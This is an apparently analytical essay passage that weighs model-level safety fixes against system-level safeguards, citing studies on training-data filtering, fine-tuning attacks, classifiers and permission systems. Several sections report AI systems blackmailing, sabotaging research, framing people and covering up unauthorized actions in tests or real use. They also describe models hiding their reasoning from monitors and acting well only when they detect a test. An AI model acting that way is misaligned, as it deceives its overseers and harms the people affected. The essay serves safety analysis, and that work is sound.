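The filter built by O'Brien and colleagues first searches each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". Documents with at least two of these terms go to a small trained classifier, which decides whether to remove them. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes all of these documents, about 8.4% of the main training data. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers found no loss of ability outside the filtered subject.

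The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. They resisted more than ten times as long as models protected by the best post-training methods.

This is less impressive when measured in money. One such attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle would be collecting good training material. They took their text from biology, chemistry and hacking datasets whose creators reported spending over $200,000 on them, and someone assembling dangerous instructions might need experts who are hard to recruit. Nobody has measured how much collecting such material would slow an attacker down.

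Filtering training data also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the models answered well. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal signals on chosen subjects, prevented this, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text. Someone who can find the right text may not need the model much, though.

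Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for behavior. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into producing it than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be rude without having learned any particular fact, whereas scientific details come from a small number of documents. Filtering is also difficult for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

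The experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions, so they can't show how a large model would do on a real laboratory task. Casper and colleagues also mention a test in which filtering didn't work on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They suggest the details of the filter may matter a lot, but developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them. For open-weight models, the case for working on the weights is strong because the alternatives are poor, even though the best available method covers only certain kinds of harm.

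### One change for every product

A developer that improves a model can protect every product built on it, including products from companies with no security staff. OpenAI quickly dealt with GPT-4o's flattery for everyone who used the model by replacing one set of weights with an earlier version. But everyone's use of the same weights had also helped spread the flattery.

The benefit is less certain if customers train the model further. Hossain and colleagues found that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In O'Brien's experiments, circuit breaking quickly stopped working after training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models gained none of the excluded knowledge.

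System-level safeguards, like changes to a model, can reach many products at once. An operating system's sandbox protects every program that runs in it, and a company could similarly offer a shared permission system for agents. Each office would still need its own list of who may do what.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes each product by its model, how it assembles the model's input, its data, tools, authority, and human supervisors. Two products with the same model can carry very different risks. A change to the model therefore works best for problems that are similar in every product, such as lying to users or explaining how to make a nerve agent, and works badly for rules that vary between products, such as which employees may open the payroll file.

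### Harms in the answer itself

A permission rule can check who receives a message but not whether the message is true or wise. If someone asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine, it can give dangerous advice without using a tool or opening a private file, so the software has no action to forbid. GPT-4o encouraged self-harm without needing either.

Separately trained classifiers weaken this argument, because they are system-level safeguards that can judge what an answer means. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, stop most attempts to extract forbidden information. But a classifier mainly lets an answer through or blocks it. Blocking a bad answer still leaves the person asking about the medicine without a good one, which training can make more likely.

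Ordinary code can sometimes check part of an answer. If an email assistant's summary says that a supplier has changed its bank details, a program could compare the new account number with the company's records and warn the user. This only works for facts that someone has already recorded in a reliable place, so it can't be used to check most advice.

The argument also depends on the harm being visible in the conversation, which it isn't in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example. O'Keefe's advice to decide case by case seems right, since training is a good way to address encouragement to self-harm but a poor way to address phishing.

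### What safeguards cost

Training is mostly a one-time cost, while a screening classifier or an approval step costs something every time it runs. If retraining costs F and an outside safeguard adds c to the cost of each request, retraining becomes cheaper after F/c requests. For example, if retraining costs $1 million and the safeguard adds a tenth of a cent per request, the break-even point is a billion requests. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would get there in ten days, but a small company might never reach it. This comparison assumes that both measures protect users equally well, which they rarely do.

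The delay and lost usefulness that safeguards cause may matter more than their cost. An agent protected by FIDES, Microsoft's information-flow system, completed little more than half as many banking tasks as an unprotected agent. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that strict safeguards can make users tired of warnings and lead them to look for workarounds.

Model-level fixes can have drawbacks too. Besides TAR, Hossain and colleagues tested two defenses that cut the accuracy of Llama models on the knowledge test from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%, which is no better than guessing. Mistakes can also take longer to correct than in system-level safeguards, where an engineer can usually fix a bad permission rule the same day. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover that a data filter failed only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model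 from scratch.

Cost is a good reason to prefer training over outside safeguards when a service has a huge number of users and a single failure does little harm. It doesn't justify skipping human approval when an agent can make a $2,000 payment, because a few seconds of a person's time costs far less than the payment. Some outside safeguards also cost almost nothing, such as giving an assistant read-only access when it only has to read.

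### A capable model with bad aims

Some researchers worry less about problems that come from people, such as hidden instructions, careless customers and criminals, than about a model that has acquired harmful aims of its own and is clever enough to get around the rules. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how to shape an advanced AI's motivations so that it won't go rogue even when it could succeed. Carlsmith treats limits on an AI's options as a separate subject that also needs work. But if those limits fail, only the AI's motivations can keep it from causing harm.

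In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes that Claude and other AI systems have hacked real systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey also expects monitoring to get harder. Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and they may have less to read as models improve. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

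Other safeguards outside the model, such as disconnecting it from the internet, should stay effective longer. But most products need a connection, and a model that is very good at hacking may find flaws in the software that enforces the limits.

Training has a similar weakness. Developers can't safely find out how a model behaves when it could really do great damage, so they have to rely on simulations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A capable model with bad aims could behave well in the simulation, and its developer might conclude that the training had worked.

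The possibility that a model has bad aims is therefore a strong reason to study how training shapes its motives, but it doesn't show that current training is more reliable than current rules. The concern applies mainly to very capable models with wide access. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written before the incidents of 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) thought that most language models at the time were fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

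### Whether trained behavior carries over

The arguments about generality, meaning and bad aims all assume that a model will apply what it learned in training to situations the training didn't include. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. It describes an attempt to correct a known fault in Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of a set of fictional tests that gave the model a strong goal and a chance to pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

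Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of bad behavior only to 15%. Rewriting the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

Training on much less similar examples worked just as well. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude has no decision of its own to make and no tools to use. Three million tokens of advice produced the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. For the final version, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

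The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misbehavior on a broader automated audit, better than the models trained on dilemmas. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test can leave the problem unsolved while removing one way to detect it.

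Training on documents can also help. The team trained a model on texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, none of them written to resemble the tests. The combination lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit from such texts also persisted through later reinforcement learning, which might have reduced it.

Research on several alignment failures gives some support for changing the model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. All ten problems already had public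 benchmarks, which made them suitable for this kind of automation. If AI does more safety research and works best where software can score the result, automation may well add to the preference for model-level fixes.

These are good results, but they come from simulations. Anthropic credits the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* with improving its models since Claude Opus 4.5, yet a later model, Claude Mythos 5, still affected real people and organizations during the UK government's hacking test. In December 2026, seven months after Kutasov's post, Lindsey, explaining a research team's priorities rather than reporting an experiment, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov's team, who also saw the most obvious method generalize poorly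 and had to try many kinds of data to find one that did better.

Training could also change what a model reveals more than what it does. If a developer penalizes a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model might stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them. Google DeepMind's safety plan warned of this danger. A careless change to a model could therefore make monitoring it less effective.

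### A layered position

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang want developers to make models more robust while assuming that the models will still sometimes fail. They reject two attitudes that they consider common. "Model fatalism" is the belief that nobody can secure a product built on a language model, because no training fully prevents prompt injection. "Model optimism" is the belief that better alignment or a stronger system prompt will be enough.

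Fixed controls would enforce any requirement that someone can state without relying on the model's judgment, such as a payment limit, a list of permitted destinations, or a person's approval for anything irreversible. Training and filters would then reduce the remaining risks. An agent may take evidence or a suggested plan from a document it reads, but only the user can authorize the agent to send a file.

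Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also suggest where to begin with different products. For a public chatbot without tools, they list better-calibrated refusals, filters, rate limits and monitoring for abuse. For an agent with access to email and a browser, they start with narrower tools, user confirmation and logs. For a company that distributes an open-weight model, their list includes signed weights and safe file formats. These protect honest users from tampered copies but do nothing to stop a malicious user, so filtering the training data would still be useful.

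The survey organizes other people's research and doesn't test its own advice. It also doesn't say how much effort each layer deserves, so a laboratory could spend nine tenths of its budget on training and still claim to follow it. The survey warns that safeguards which work separately may fail together. For example, a malicious document could distort a search, which distorts a summary, which triggers an action, while each safeguard checks only its own part.

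Layers of safeguards can also support each other. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could host a model trained on data containing little dangerous biology, then give vetted scientists access to a database on the subject. The scientists could do their work because the filtered model can still use information in its input, although this ability is a weakness when a stranger controls that input. An ordinary access rule would keep everyone else out of the database, as long as the company kept the model's weights private.
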